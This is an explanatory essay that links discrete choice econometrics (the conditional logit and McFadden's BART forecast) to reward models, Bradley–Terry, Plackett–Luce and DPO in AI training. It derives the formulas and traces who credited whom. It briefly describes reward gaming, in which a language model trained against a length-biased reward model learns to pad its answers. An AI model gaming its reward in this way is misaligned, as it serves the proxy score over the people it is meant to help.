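# Discrete choice econometrics and AI reward models: what the older field had worked out

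## Learning what people value from the choices they make

Discrete choice econometrics is the branch of economics that estimates what people value from the options they pick, such as the bus over the car, or a flat near work over a house further out. A reward model gives each response of an AI system a numerical score, and its developers fit it so that the scores predict which of two responses people will prefer. Both methods use the same formula, which economists call the conditional logit, and both face the difficulties that come with it. Economists have worked on those difficulties since the early 1970s, while developers began fitting reward models to the output of language models around 2019. Companies use such scores to train the assistants that millions of people consult, so it matters in practice how much of the older work carries over.

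### The two practices

A language model trained only on internet text does little except continue the text it is given. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model named George W. Bush and then went on to Florida politics, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. This example comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which also explains how developers turn such a model into an assistant. The standard method dates from 2022, when OpenAI published InstructGPT, whose methods it then used for ChatGPT.

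The developer first trains the language model on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns the format. Annotators then read a prompt and two responses and mark the one they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices (OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage). The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. In the last stage, the language model answers more prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The process is therefore called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The training objective also includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the score is at best a proxy for what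 people want, as Lambert explains, and an algorithm that optimizes a proxy without restraint ends up exploiting its errors.

RLHF is now only part of this later training. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. They still use human comparisons where no such check exists, as with tone, tact and how much to explain.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities. A response's implicit reward is how far training has raised its probability above that baseline. Lambert credits DPO with solving the same optimization problem with fewer components. *A Survey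 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same problems as other methods that use one reward to represent people who disagree, because it includes no theory of whose preferences count.

Economists typically start from choices that people have already made. In 1971 Daniel McFadden, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics for his work on discrete choice, set out to forecast how people travel within a city. Planners at the time divided a city into zones and assumed, by analogy with gravity, that traffic between two zones increased with their size and decreased with the travel time between them. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that such a model was of little use for rerouting a bus line or opening a railway. He proposed modelling individual travellers instead, using details such as the number of blocks to the bus stop, the wait, and whether a car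 was available for the trip. After fitting utilities to the choices of a sample of travellers, an economist can change the bus route in the model and work out how many of them would switch.

In *Human Preference Models*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Koyejo equates "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning. Economists usually model utility as a weighted sum of a few measured attributes, such as time and price, so each weight shows how much an attribute matters. A reward model instead processes the whole text through a neural network, in which no single weight represents a particular preference.

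The choices also differ in kind. A commuter who picks the slow bus has to ride it, whereas an annotator picks between two answers, often to somebody else's question, and moves on to the next pair. Economists call the commuter's kind of choice revealed preference, and they call choices made under experimental conditions, such as an annotator's, stated preference. Transport researchers were familiar with the trade-off between them by the time of Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*. Stated preferences let the analyst vary the options and ask about products that do not exist yet, but Small considered it an open question how accurately they describe what people actually do.

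### Utility with an unseen part

The idea that joins the two practices is the random utility model. On this account a person picks the option with the highest utility, and the analyst can see only some of what makes up that utility. In one line:

utility = systematic part + unseen part, or *U* = *V* + *ε*

Here *V* is what the analyst can work out from the recorded features of the option and the person, and *ε* (epsilon) is everything else that affected the choice.

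A commuter can take the bus, which costs $2 and takes 40 minutes, or drive, which costs $9 with parking and takes 25. The analyst uses those four numbers, and perhaps her income, to compute a *V* for the bus and a *V* for the car. Even if the car has the higher *V*, she might take the bus one day because she has a novel to finish. The analyst can't observe that reason, so its influence on her choice is part of *ε*. But the analyst can still say that among many commuters who face the same numbers, some fraction will have a reason strong enough to outweigh the gap between the two *V*s, and that this fraction shrinks as the gap widens.

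Lambert gives two answers to the question of how to sleep better. One is a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room, and the other has headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. A reward model assigns each answer a *V* based on its text. But an annotator's preference also depends on things outside the text, such as whether she is reading on a phone or has heard the advice about caffeine too often. So the model can only give a probability, say 70 per cent, that she will prefer the longer answer.

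To get from *V* to a probability, the analyst has to assume a distribution for *ε*. The usual assumption in both fields leads to the conditional logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that the standard reward model is a logit with two options. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also introduces reward learning through random utility and the discrete choice literature.

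Both fields then fit *V* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70 of 100 annotators picked the longer of two answers, a score gap that implies a 70 per cent chance of that pick makes their choices more probable than a gap that implies 50 or 95 per cent.

Researchers have long disagreed about where the randomness comes from. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts two interpretations. Psychologists who worked on the early models thought choice itself was probabilistic, so the same person might choose differently when given the same options again. McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. In his interpretation, *ε* includes lasting differences in taste between people that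 the analyst has not measured.

A developer may be unable to tell from a data set whether annotators are each undecided or disagree with one another. If nobody records who made which choice, a hundred annotators who waver between short and long answers produce the same even split as fifty who always want short ones and fifty who always want long ones. A medium-length answer might suit everyone in the first group tolerably well but nobody in the second. Koyejo notes that most machine learning applications pool the data across individuals.

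### Prediction, tastes and welfare

The most modest aim of fitting a choice model is to predict choices, such as how many commuters will take the train or which of two answers the next annotator will pick. Another aim is to learn tastes, meaning how much weight people give to each feature of an option. Small begins with the difference between these aims, noting that a designer has to know how people will use a facility and, to build it cost-effectively, how much they value its particular features.

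The third aim is to judge welfare, meaning whether people are better off under one arrangement than another, and by how much. In work that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences singles out, Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and McFadden built a choice model of outdoor recreation in Alaska and used it to estimate the welfare that Alaskans lost from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Some AI researchers know of this aim. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models, credits McFadden with a tractable framework for estimating both preferences and welfare from choice data.

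A model can predict well and still be wrong about people's tastes. The classic case is McFadden's forecast for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the electric railway then being built around San Francisco, and McFadden himself pointed out the problem. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the later sample again in 1975, after trains had started running. The official forecast, loosely based on a gravity model, predicted that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's model predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

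Yet to some extent, he wrote in Access Magazine, "we were right for the wrong reasons". The model overstated people's willingness to walk to public transport, so it understated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overstated how much people would use buses once BART opened. Errors like these can cancel in a total, but they would hardly have cancelled for a planner using the same model to decide how much parking the stations needed.

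Length gives an easy illustration for reward models. Suppose that in some set of comparisons the longer answer is nearly always the more complete one, and that annotators care only about completeness. A reward model that simply scores length will then predict nearly every comparison in the set. A language model that trains against it will learn to pad. (Length bias is among the troubles of RLHF that Lambert lists.)

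The mistake is harmless only while the options stay the same, and RLHF changes them because training keeps producing answers unlike the ones annotators compared. The reward model then has to score a new kind of option, as McFadden's model did when the railway opened. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) focuses entirely on predicting choices that nobody has yet observed. It warns that the logit gets these predictions wrong when the utilities of different options are correlated.

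Even correctly estimated weights do not necessarily measure welfare. McFadden observed that people respond more to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the depreciation of the car. A model with a small weight on depreciation will therefore predict driving well and correctly describe how drivers decide. But a dollar lost to depreciation leaves the driver as poor as a dollar spent on parking, so an economist who used the fitted weights to value a transport policy would undercount a real cost. A developer faces the same problem when annotators prefer the more confident of two answers because they have no time to check which one is correct.

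Measuring welfare also involves adding up gains and losses across people. Suppose six in ten annotators always choose an answer with jokes, though the plain version would have served them nearly as well, and the other four find the jokes insulting. The comparisons show a six-to-four split however strongly the four object, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data will score the answer with jokes higher. The votes alone cannot show whether that outcome is better for the ten as a group.

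This matters more for AI developers than for most transport planners, because RLHF trains a language model to score as high as it can. The score then serves as a measure of what is good for people, even if the developer has so far checked only whether it predicts comparisons set aside for testing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that standard reward learning can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody deliberately chose for weighing one person's interests against another's.

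Using a score in that way requires several earlier steps, and their order matters. The analyst must first write down the model, including its assumptions about *ε*, and then ask what the data can determine, since some quantities stay undetermined however many comparisons the annotators supply. Next, the analyst tests the assumptions, in particular what the model implies when two options closely resemble each other, and then allows tastes to differ from one person to the next. The analyst infers welfare from the estimates last, because an error at any earlier step carries over into the welfare figure.

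## Writing a reward model as a conditional logit

Deriving the conditional logit from *U* = *V* + *ε* takes a few lines of algebra and leads directly to the loss that developers minimize to train a reward model.

### From Gumbel noise to Bradley–Terry

The step assumes that each option's *ε* is an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution. The probability that a draw falls below *c* is then exp(−exp(−*c*)). The distribution is shaped like a lopsided bell with a longer right tail. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, lists two useful features. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, and the largest of several Gumbel draws is again Gumbel.

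Take two answers, A and B, and write *d* for the gap *V*(A) − *V*(B). An annotator prefers A when *V*(A) + *ε*(A) exceeds *V*(B) + *ε*(B), which means that *ε*(B) must be smaller than *ε*(A) + *d*. Suppose *ε*(A) happens to equal *t*. The probability that *ε*(B) falls below *t* + *d* is then exp(−e^(−*t*) e^(−*d*)). The analyst weights this by the density of *ε*(A) at *t*, which is e^(−*t*) exp(−e^(−*t*)), and integrates over every possible *t*. Substituting *s* = e^(−*t*) leaves an easy integral:

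P(A preferred to B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−*s*(1 + e^(−*d*))) d*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The result is the logistic curve, 1 / [1 + exp(−*d*)], which machine learning researchers call the sigmoid and write σ(*d*). Since *d* = *V*(A) − *V*(B), multiplying the top and bottom by exp(*V*(A)) gives exp(*V*(A)) / [exp(*V*(A)) + exp(*V*(B))], which is the Bradley–Terry model.

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 0.82, which is odds of about 4.5 to 1. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because the formula depends only on the gap.

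For more than two options, Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, reduces the problem to the case just solved. He sets one option against the best of all its rivals. Because the largest of several Gumbel draws is Gumbel too, this best rival behaves like a single option whose systematic utility is the logarithm of the summed exp(*V*) of the rivals (a logsum, which economists also use to measure welfare). The two-option formula then gives

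P(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ)

which is the conditional logit, or in machine learning the softmax. Adding a third answer with a reward of 1.0 to the example gives probabilities of about 63, 23 and 14 per cent for the rewards of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. A is still 4.5 times as likely to win as B, as IIA requires.

The noise term *ε* does not have to follow a Gumbel distribution. If it is normal instead, the result is the probit model, whose probabilities have no closed formula when there are several options. Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed such a model in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, but conceded that the logit was extremely attractive for its computational simplicity. With only two options, the logit and probit curves differ little except in the tails, so the choice between them matters less for a reward model trained on pairs than for a transport model with six ways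 of getting to work.

### The likelihood of a set of comparisons

A developer replaces *V* with *r*(*x*, *y*), the score that a neural network gives to answer *y* when the prompt is *x*. The network assigns to each recorded choice the probability σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)). Maximum likelihood maximizes the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

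loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected))

Lambert derives this loss and notes that some papers write it in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(*r*(*x*, rejected) − *r*(*x*, chosen))). In econometric terms, it is the negative log-likelihood of a logit with two options.

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator picks answer A, which has reward 2.0, and 1.70 if she picks the other. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the reward gap is one minus the probability that the network gave to the recorded choice. Training on a choice of A therefore widens the gap, with a slope of 0.18, and training on a choice of the other answer narrows it, with a slope of 0.82. These effects balance when 82 per cent of annotators choose A, so the fitted gap gives a predicted probability that matches the observed share.

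If utility is a weighted sum of measured features, *V* = *β*·*z*, then the utility gap becomes *β*·(*z*(A) − *z*(B)), and fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. For the commuter choosing between bus and car, with invented weights of −0.2 per dollar and −0.06 per minute, the bus gains 1.4 for being $7 cheaper and loses 0.9 for being 15 minutes slower. The gap is 0.5, so 62 per cent of such commuters take the bus.

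This regression has no intercept, because an intercept would give a fixed bonus to whichever option the analyst listed first. Swapping A and B should only change a probability of 0.82 to 0.18. Economists often include a constant for the bus, which acts as another feature of the bus and captures what people like or dislike about buses apart from price and time. "Answer A", by contrast, is only a position on a screen, so a developer would add a constant for it only to correct for annotators who favour that position.

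In the usual design that Lambert describes, the language model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, *h*(*x*, *y*), and the small extra layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, *w*·*h*(*x*, *y*). The difference in reward between two answers is therefore *w*·(*h*(A) − *h*(B)). This is still logistic regression on feature differences with no intercept, except that training adjusts the features as well as the weights.

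### Rankings

Annotators can also rank several answers, and the Gumbel assumption covers this case too. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on modelling votes, points to a proof. If *U* has Gumbel noise, then e^(−*U*) is an exponential random variable, which statisticians use to model memoryless waiting times. If e^(−*U*) is each answer's finishing time in a race, the answer with the highest utility finishes first. When it does, the time the others have already run gives no information about how much longer they will need, so the contest for second place is a new race among them.

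The probability of a whole ranking is therefore a product of conditional logits: the choice of the winner from the full set, then the choice of the runner-up from the rest, and so on. For answers with rewards of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.63 × 0.62, or about 0.39. A ranking of three answers enters the data as two choices, so software for the ordinary logit can fit the model.

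In machine learning this is called the Plackett–Luce model. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994), economists introduced it in 1981 as the rank-ordered logit, while marketing researchers, who had formulated it independently, called it the exploded logit. The paper brought the model to sociology with a survey of 475 physicians about which kinds of life support they would be more or less willing to withdraw.

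Their paper also covers details that matter when collecting rankings of AI answers. If a respondent ranks only her top three of six items, the product stops after three terms. The direction of ranking matters because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. In the example, a model in which people pick the worst item first and work upwards gives the same order a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.39. A developer might instead split the ranking into its three pairs and fit each as a separate Bradley–Terry comparison, but that treats one ranking as three independent judgements and so overstates how much the annotator has revealed. Econometricians have also found that the weights they estimate often shrink as they include lower places in the ranking, perhaps because people take less care when ordering things they do not want.

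### DPO as a logit with a different index

DPO fits the same model. Its derivation begins with the last stage of RLHF, in which the developer looks for a policy *π* (the language model's probabilities over answers) that maximizes

average reward − *λ* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

Here *π*₀ is the starting model and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*/*π*₀) over the answers that the new model produces. For any given prompt, the best policy is

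*π*\*(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*λ*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *λ* log(*π*\*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)) + *λ* log *Z*(*x*)

Substituting this expression into the objective gives *λ* log *Z*(*x*) − *λ* KL(*π*, *π*\*). The first term does not depend on *π*, and the divergence is zero when *π* equals *π*\* and positive otherwise, so *π*\* maximizes the objective.

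DPO takes the expression for the reward and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so *λ* log *Z*(*x*) appears on both sides of the gap and cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*λ* log(*π*(A)/*π*₀(A)) − *λ* log(*π*(B)/*π*₀(B)))

This is a conditional logit whose systematic utility, or index, is the implicit reward. The implicit reward is *λ* times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before training.

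*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a small case in which the two "answers" are to keep or to replace an engine with low mileage. The rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, *λ* is 0.5, and the starting policy keeps the engine 60 per cent of the time. The best policy keeps it 96.8 per cent of the time. With those percentages, *λ* log(*π*\*/*π*₀) is 0.24 for keeping and −1.26 for replacing. Both numbers are 0.76 below the original rewards, so the gap is still 1.5 and the implied preference probability is still 0.82.

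The formula for *π*\* is a conditional logit, with *r*/*λ* + log *π*₀ as its systematic utility. RLHF therefore involves two logits, one for the annotator choosing between answers and one for the trained language model producing them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* derives the language model's logit without any Gumbel noise, by describing a decision maker who is penalized for departing from a default. The paper adds that calculating this policy exactly requires knowing all the available options. Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, but DPO avoids the problem because *Z*(*x*) cancels.

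### Two vocabularies

Much of the distance between the fields is a matter of names.

| Discrete choice econometrics | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Decision maker, respondent | Annotator, labeller |
| Choice situation | Prompt |
| Choice set | The responses on the screen |
| Attributes of an option | Embedding or hidden state of the text |
| Systematic utility, *V* | Reward, *r*(*x*, *y*) |
| Unseen part of utility, *ε* | Label noise |
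| Conditional logit probability | Softmax |
| Conditional logit with two options | Bradley–Terry model |
| Logistic distribution function | Sigmoid |
| Log-likelihood, to maximize | Cross-entropy loss, to minimize |
| Rank-ordered or exploded logit | Plackett–Luce model |
| Coefficients, *β* | Network parameters, *θ* |
| Stated preference survey | Preference data set |

Economists use *β* for the weights on attributes, while most DPO papers use it for the strength of the penalty, which is *λ* in the derivation above.

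### Where the equivalence stops

A reward model can have the same formula as a conditional logit without having the same interpretation. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that analysts could use, or misuse, the logit without referring to a theory of choice. A developer can likewise treat the reward model as a classifier that predicts labels well, without claiming that it measures anyone's utility.

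Economists can usually learn more from their weights because the attributes have names. *Miscellaneous models*, a guide to choice modelling software, reports estimates from a close relative of the conditional logit for travellers choosing among train, plane and car. The weight on a minute outside the vehicle is about four times the weight on a minute inside it, so cutting a minute of waiting is worth more to travellers than cutting a minute of riding. A reward model's last layer also has weights, but they multiply unnamed features produced by training. A developer could rotate the features and the weights together and get identical rewards for every answer, so an analyst has no meaningful coefficients to report.

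A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons also differs in having no variables that describe the chooser. Economists usually have such variables, and their standard software is designed to use them. The manual for Stata's *cmclogit*, a command that fits what Stata calls McFadden's choice model, distinguishes variables that differ between the options from variables that describe only the case, such as the traveller's income. Income adds the same amount to every option's utility, and so cancels, unless the analyst lets its effect differ between the bus and the car.

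Economic data often include a price and the option of buying nothing. With a price, the analyst can convert other weights into money. In the invented bus example, dividing −0.06 per minute by −0.2 per dollar values travel time at 30 cents a minute, or $18 an hour. When people can buy nothing, their choices also show whether they think any product on offer is worth buying. A standard comparison of two AI answers has no price and no option to reject both, so an annotator who finds both useless still has to mark one as better.

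*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a wider difference of purpose between an "inference culture" that tries to understand the world and a "control culture" that tries to act in it. An economist who estimates a weight badly publishes a wrong number, while a developer who makes the same mistake trains a language model on it.

### Why Bradley–Terry works, and whether anyone needs it

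Bradley and Terry's model suits tournaments, in which the same players meet repeatedly. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask why it should work for reward models, where a typical answer appears in only one comparison. They contrast this with public chatbot leaderboards, one of which ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. With one comparison per answer, *N* answers yield only *N*/2 comparisons, but the number needed to estimate *N* separate scores from random pairings grows at least in proportion to *N* log *N*. For 10,000 answers, the developer has 5,000 comparisons and would need roughly 92,000, ignoring constant factors.

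The solution is to make the reward a function of an answer's features instead of estimating a separate score for each answer. Every comparison then adds information about that function, which can also score answers that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the model to a statistician's 1973 paper, which made the score a weighted sum of covariates. The problem would hardly have puzzled an economist. No two commuters in McFadden's sample made exactly the same trip, but every trip had a cost and a duration, and he estimated weights on those.

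For neural networks, Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The theorem treats the embedding as fixed and assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of it. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it does little to explain why reward models work in practice. The main term in the error bound shrinks like *n*^(−*k*/(*k*+*d*)), where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* is the dimension of the embedding and *k* grows with the smoothness of the reward. With *d* at 2,000 and *k* at 4, a thousand times as many comparisons would reduce that term by only a little over 1 per cent. If reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, the more likely reason is that pretraining has already arranged the embedding so that a few directions in it capture most of what annotators care about.

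The same analysis shows that lopsided comparisons are poor evidence about the size of a reward gap. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a small change in preference probability, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, corresponds to a large change in the gap, from 4.6 to 6.9. Telling those two probabilities apart takes a great many annotators, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

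They also argue that Bradley–Terry is not necessary. If the developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, the reward model just has to put them in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that equally well. They instead ignore the pairing, label each answer as a winner or a loser, and train a classifier to predict the label from the answer's features. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. Any standard classification software can fit this model.

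They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two data sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of annotators, with noise added so that between 5 and 38 per cent of the labels were wrong. To test each new reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of 500 answers, then scored its choice with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers generally did better and lost less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

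The noise in these experiments followed a logistic curve in the reward gap, so the simulated annotators fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the model did worse than the classifiers, the cause therefore can't have been a wrong assumption about *ε*, and was probably how the methods handle limited, noisy data. The simulation also gave all annotators the same reward, so it doesn't show how the methods compare when annotators' preferences differ.

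Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts improved the results, most of all when the answers to a single prompt were alike. Same-prompt pairs of similar quality often produced reward models that were hardly useful. Logit theory explains how this fits with the advice to compare answers that are close in reward. The information that a pair gives about the weight on a feature is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared difference in that feature, where *p* is the preference probability. A good pair therefore differs in its features but still divides annotators. Near-copies also divide annotators, but they provide almost no information because their features barely differ. The preferences in these experiments came from a reward model, which can score any answer on its own, so the results don't show whether people can judge which of two answers to unrelated questions is better.

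The argument that order is enough holds for picking the best of 500 answers, and Sun and colleagues claim it only for methods of that sort. It does not hold for RLHF with a penalty, where the best policy depends on exp(*r*/*λ*) and therefore on the size of the reward gaps. In the engine example, shrinking the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 would preserve the order, but the best policy would keep the engine 80 per cent of the time instead of 97. A developer who trains against the reward this way, or who wants to average it over people, needs the gaps to be right.

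## How two fields reached the same formula, and whether one was ignored

Psychologists and statisticians had the formula for choices between two options long before anyone used it to forecast rail travel or train chatbots. Economists adopted it from them in the 1960s. Half a century later, AI researchers took it from the same psychologists and statisticians, so they did not automatically get the economists' additions.

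### From psychophysics to highways

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled how well people can judge which of two stimuli is stronger, such as which of two weights is heavier. He assumed that a person perceives a stimulus of true strength *V* as *V* plus a normally distributed error. The chance of judging the first stimulus stronger is then Φ((*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and *σ* measures the spread of the errors. This is the two-option probit. McFadden recounts this history in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), and remarks that Thurstone's formula becomes a model of economic choice if *V* plus its error stands for satisfaction.

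The logistic version came from chess. In 1929 Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else. He gave each player a strength *w*, set the chance that player 1 beats player 2 at *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂), and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula, now called the Bradley-Terry model, for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time.

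R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, extended the formula to any number of options in 1959, and he did it without assuming any noise. He started from IIA, the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Pick one option, *o*, as a reference, and let *w*(*i*) be the odds of choosing *i* over *o* when only those two are available. By the axiom the odds are the same in a larger set, so P(*i*) = *w*(*i*) × P(*o*). The probabilities must add up to one, which gives

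P(*i*) = *w*(*i*) / Σⱼ *w*(*j*)

Writing *w* as exp(*V*) turns this into the conditional logit. McFadden explains that the axiom appealed to experimenters because it let them deduce how people would choose from larger sets using cheap two-option experiments. A year later the economist Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's work into economics, named random utility maximization, and proved that choices obeying Luce's axiom are always consistent with it.

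McFadden came to the problem in 1965, when Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked for help with her thesis on how California's highway department chose freeway routes. He proposed Luce's formula with *V* as a weighted sum of each route's measured attributes, such as construction cost, length and the parkland it would take. The weights would describe the officials' tastes. McFadden also wrote a program to estimate them by maximum likelihood, but this was difficult with the computers of the day, and Cottingham finished her thesis before the program worked.

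McFadden called the model the conditional logit because it gives the distribution of demand conditional on the set of feasible options. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* appeared as a working paper in 1972 and was published in 1974. By then other economists had the formula too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites multinomial logit models from 1969 and 1970, and treats McFadden's derivation from an economic theory of a population's choices as the new part. McFadden himself calls his statistical model a small contribution that was obvious in retrospect, and thinks it received more attention than its rivals because he connected it directly to consumer theory.

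That connection changed what the noise meant. Economists who took consumer theory to data before the 1960s usually imagined one representative consumer and put any deviation down to errors of measurement or mistakes by the consumer, where McFadden saw unrecorded differences between people. He also proved that independent, identically distributed noise produces Luce's formula only if the noise is Gumbel. (Tony Marley had already shown that Gumbel noise is enough.)

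McFadden and Marcel Richter worked out which choice probabilities a population of utility maximizers could produce, whatever the distribution of the noise. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 70 per cent prefer C to A. McFadden and Richter's condition rules out this combination. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200 per cent, and here they add up to 210. An analyst can check this before fitting any model.

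### The BART forecast in full

McFadden saw BART as a decisive test of whether the method could forecast demand for a kind of transport that travellers had never used. His lecture reports on 631 people whom his team interviewed after the trains had started running. The results cover the other modes as well as BART, where the forecast was almost exactly right.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share, % (standard error) | Actual share, % |
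|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 (11.4) | 59.9 |
| Shared car | 22.9 (10.7) | 21.7 |
| Bus | 14.9 (3.7) | 12.2 |
| BART | 6.3 (2.5) | 6.2 |

McFadden concedes that, given those standard errors, his team was lucky to come so close. A 95 per cent interval around the BART figure runs from about 1 to 11 per cent. That excludes the official forecast of 15 per cent, but a planner could not have known from the model whether to expect 4 per cent or 9.

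The lecture also breaks the predictions down by how each person actually travelled. The average predicted probability of taking BART was 29 per cent for the 39 people who took it and 4 per cent for the 378 who drove alone. The model therefore picked out likely riders fairly well, which is better evidence for it than the matching totals.

The weakest part of the forecast was the constant for BART, which represented whatever people would like or dislike about the trains apart from time and cost. No one had chosen BART yet, so the 1972 data contained no information about it. McFadden later judged his team's methods for assigning that constant and predicting which modes the new riders would abandon to be far inferior to current practice. He wrote in Access Magazine that one improvement was to add stated preferences, by asking people many more questions about carefully structured hypothetical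 choices.

### What the early RLHF papers credited

The charge that AI researchers neglected econometrics could mean that they did not know the formula, used it without crediting its source, or ignored faults economists had already found in it. The evidence on these charges is mixed.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and said which showed the better behaviour. The reward model assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the two clips' total rewards were the inputs to the two-option logit.

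Christiano and colleagues credit the Bradley–Terry model and the choice rule of Luce and Roger Shepard, and they compare rewards to Elo ratings in chess. In the usual logistic version of Elo, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a reward gap of 1.5 is worth about 260 points. They do not mention McFadden in the passage crediting these sources, but this is a minor omission because, for two options, the credit belongs to the statisticians and psychologists, and McFadden started from their work too.

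Christiano and colleagues present their work as an extension of earlier research on learning from preferences. Some of that research assumed that reward was linear in hand-coded features, which is the same as the weighted sum of attributes used in economics. They describe their contribution as scale, with neural networks in place of the hand-coded features.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave less credit to earlier choice models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they applied the method to language models and asked people to pick the best of four texts, so that each labeller would get more use out of reading the prompt. Their loss is the log-probability of the chosen text under a conditional logit with four options, printed without its minus sign. This is closer to McFadden's model than to Bradley and Terry's, but they name no choice model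 where they present the loss, and they cite Christiano and colleagues for the practice of asking people to pick.

Two papers can't show what a whole field had read. Other machine learning researchers were using the economists' terms well before either paper appeared. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh published *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* in 2007, and Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia published *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* in 2012.

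Stanford now teaches the connection between the two fields. Its textbook on machine learning from human preferences names Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce and McFadden as sources of its basic models, and calls Bradley–Terry the mathematical backbone of methods such as DPO. Koyejo's slides for the course mention the BART forecast, and the reading list includes two standard works of discrete choice econometrics alongside the DPO paper. In one exercise, students design a choice model for judging a language model and decide whether to pool people's responses.

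The attributions contain small errors. The textbook says that Bradley and Terry introduced their model to rank chess players, but that was Zermelo's purpose. One slide gives Luce's 1959 book the title of McFadden's conditional logit paper. Neither error affects the mathematics, but a student who follows the slide to Luce will not find the economics.

### The path through bus engines

A second line of work connects the fields through choices that have consequences later. In 1987 the economist John Rust studied the man who maintained the buses of Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide each month whether to keep a worn engine or replace it. Keeping the engine saves money now, but next month it will have more miles on it. Rust therefore gave each action *a* in each state *s* a value that includes the future:

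*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *δ* × expected *V*(next state)

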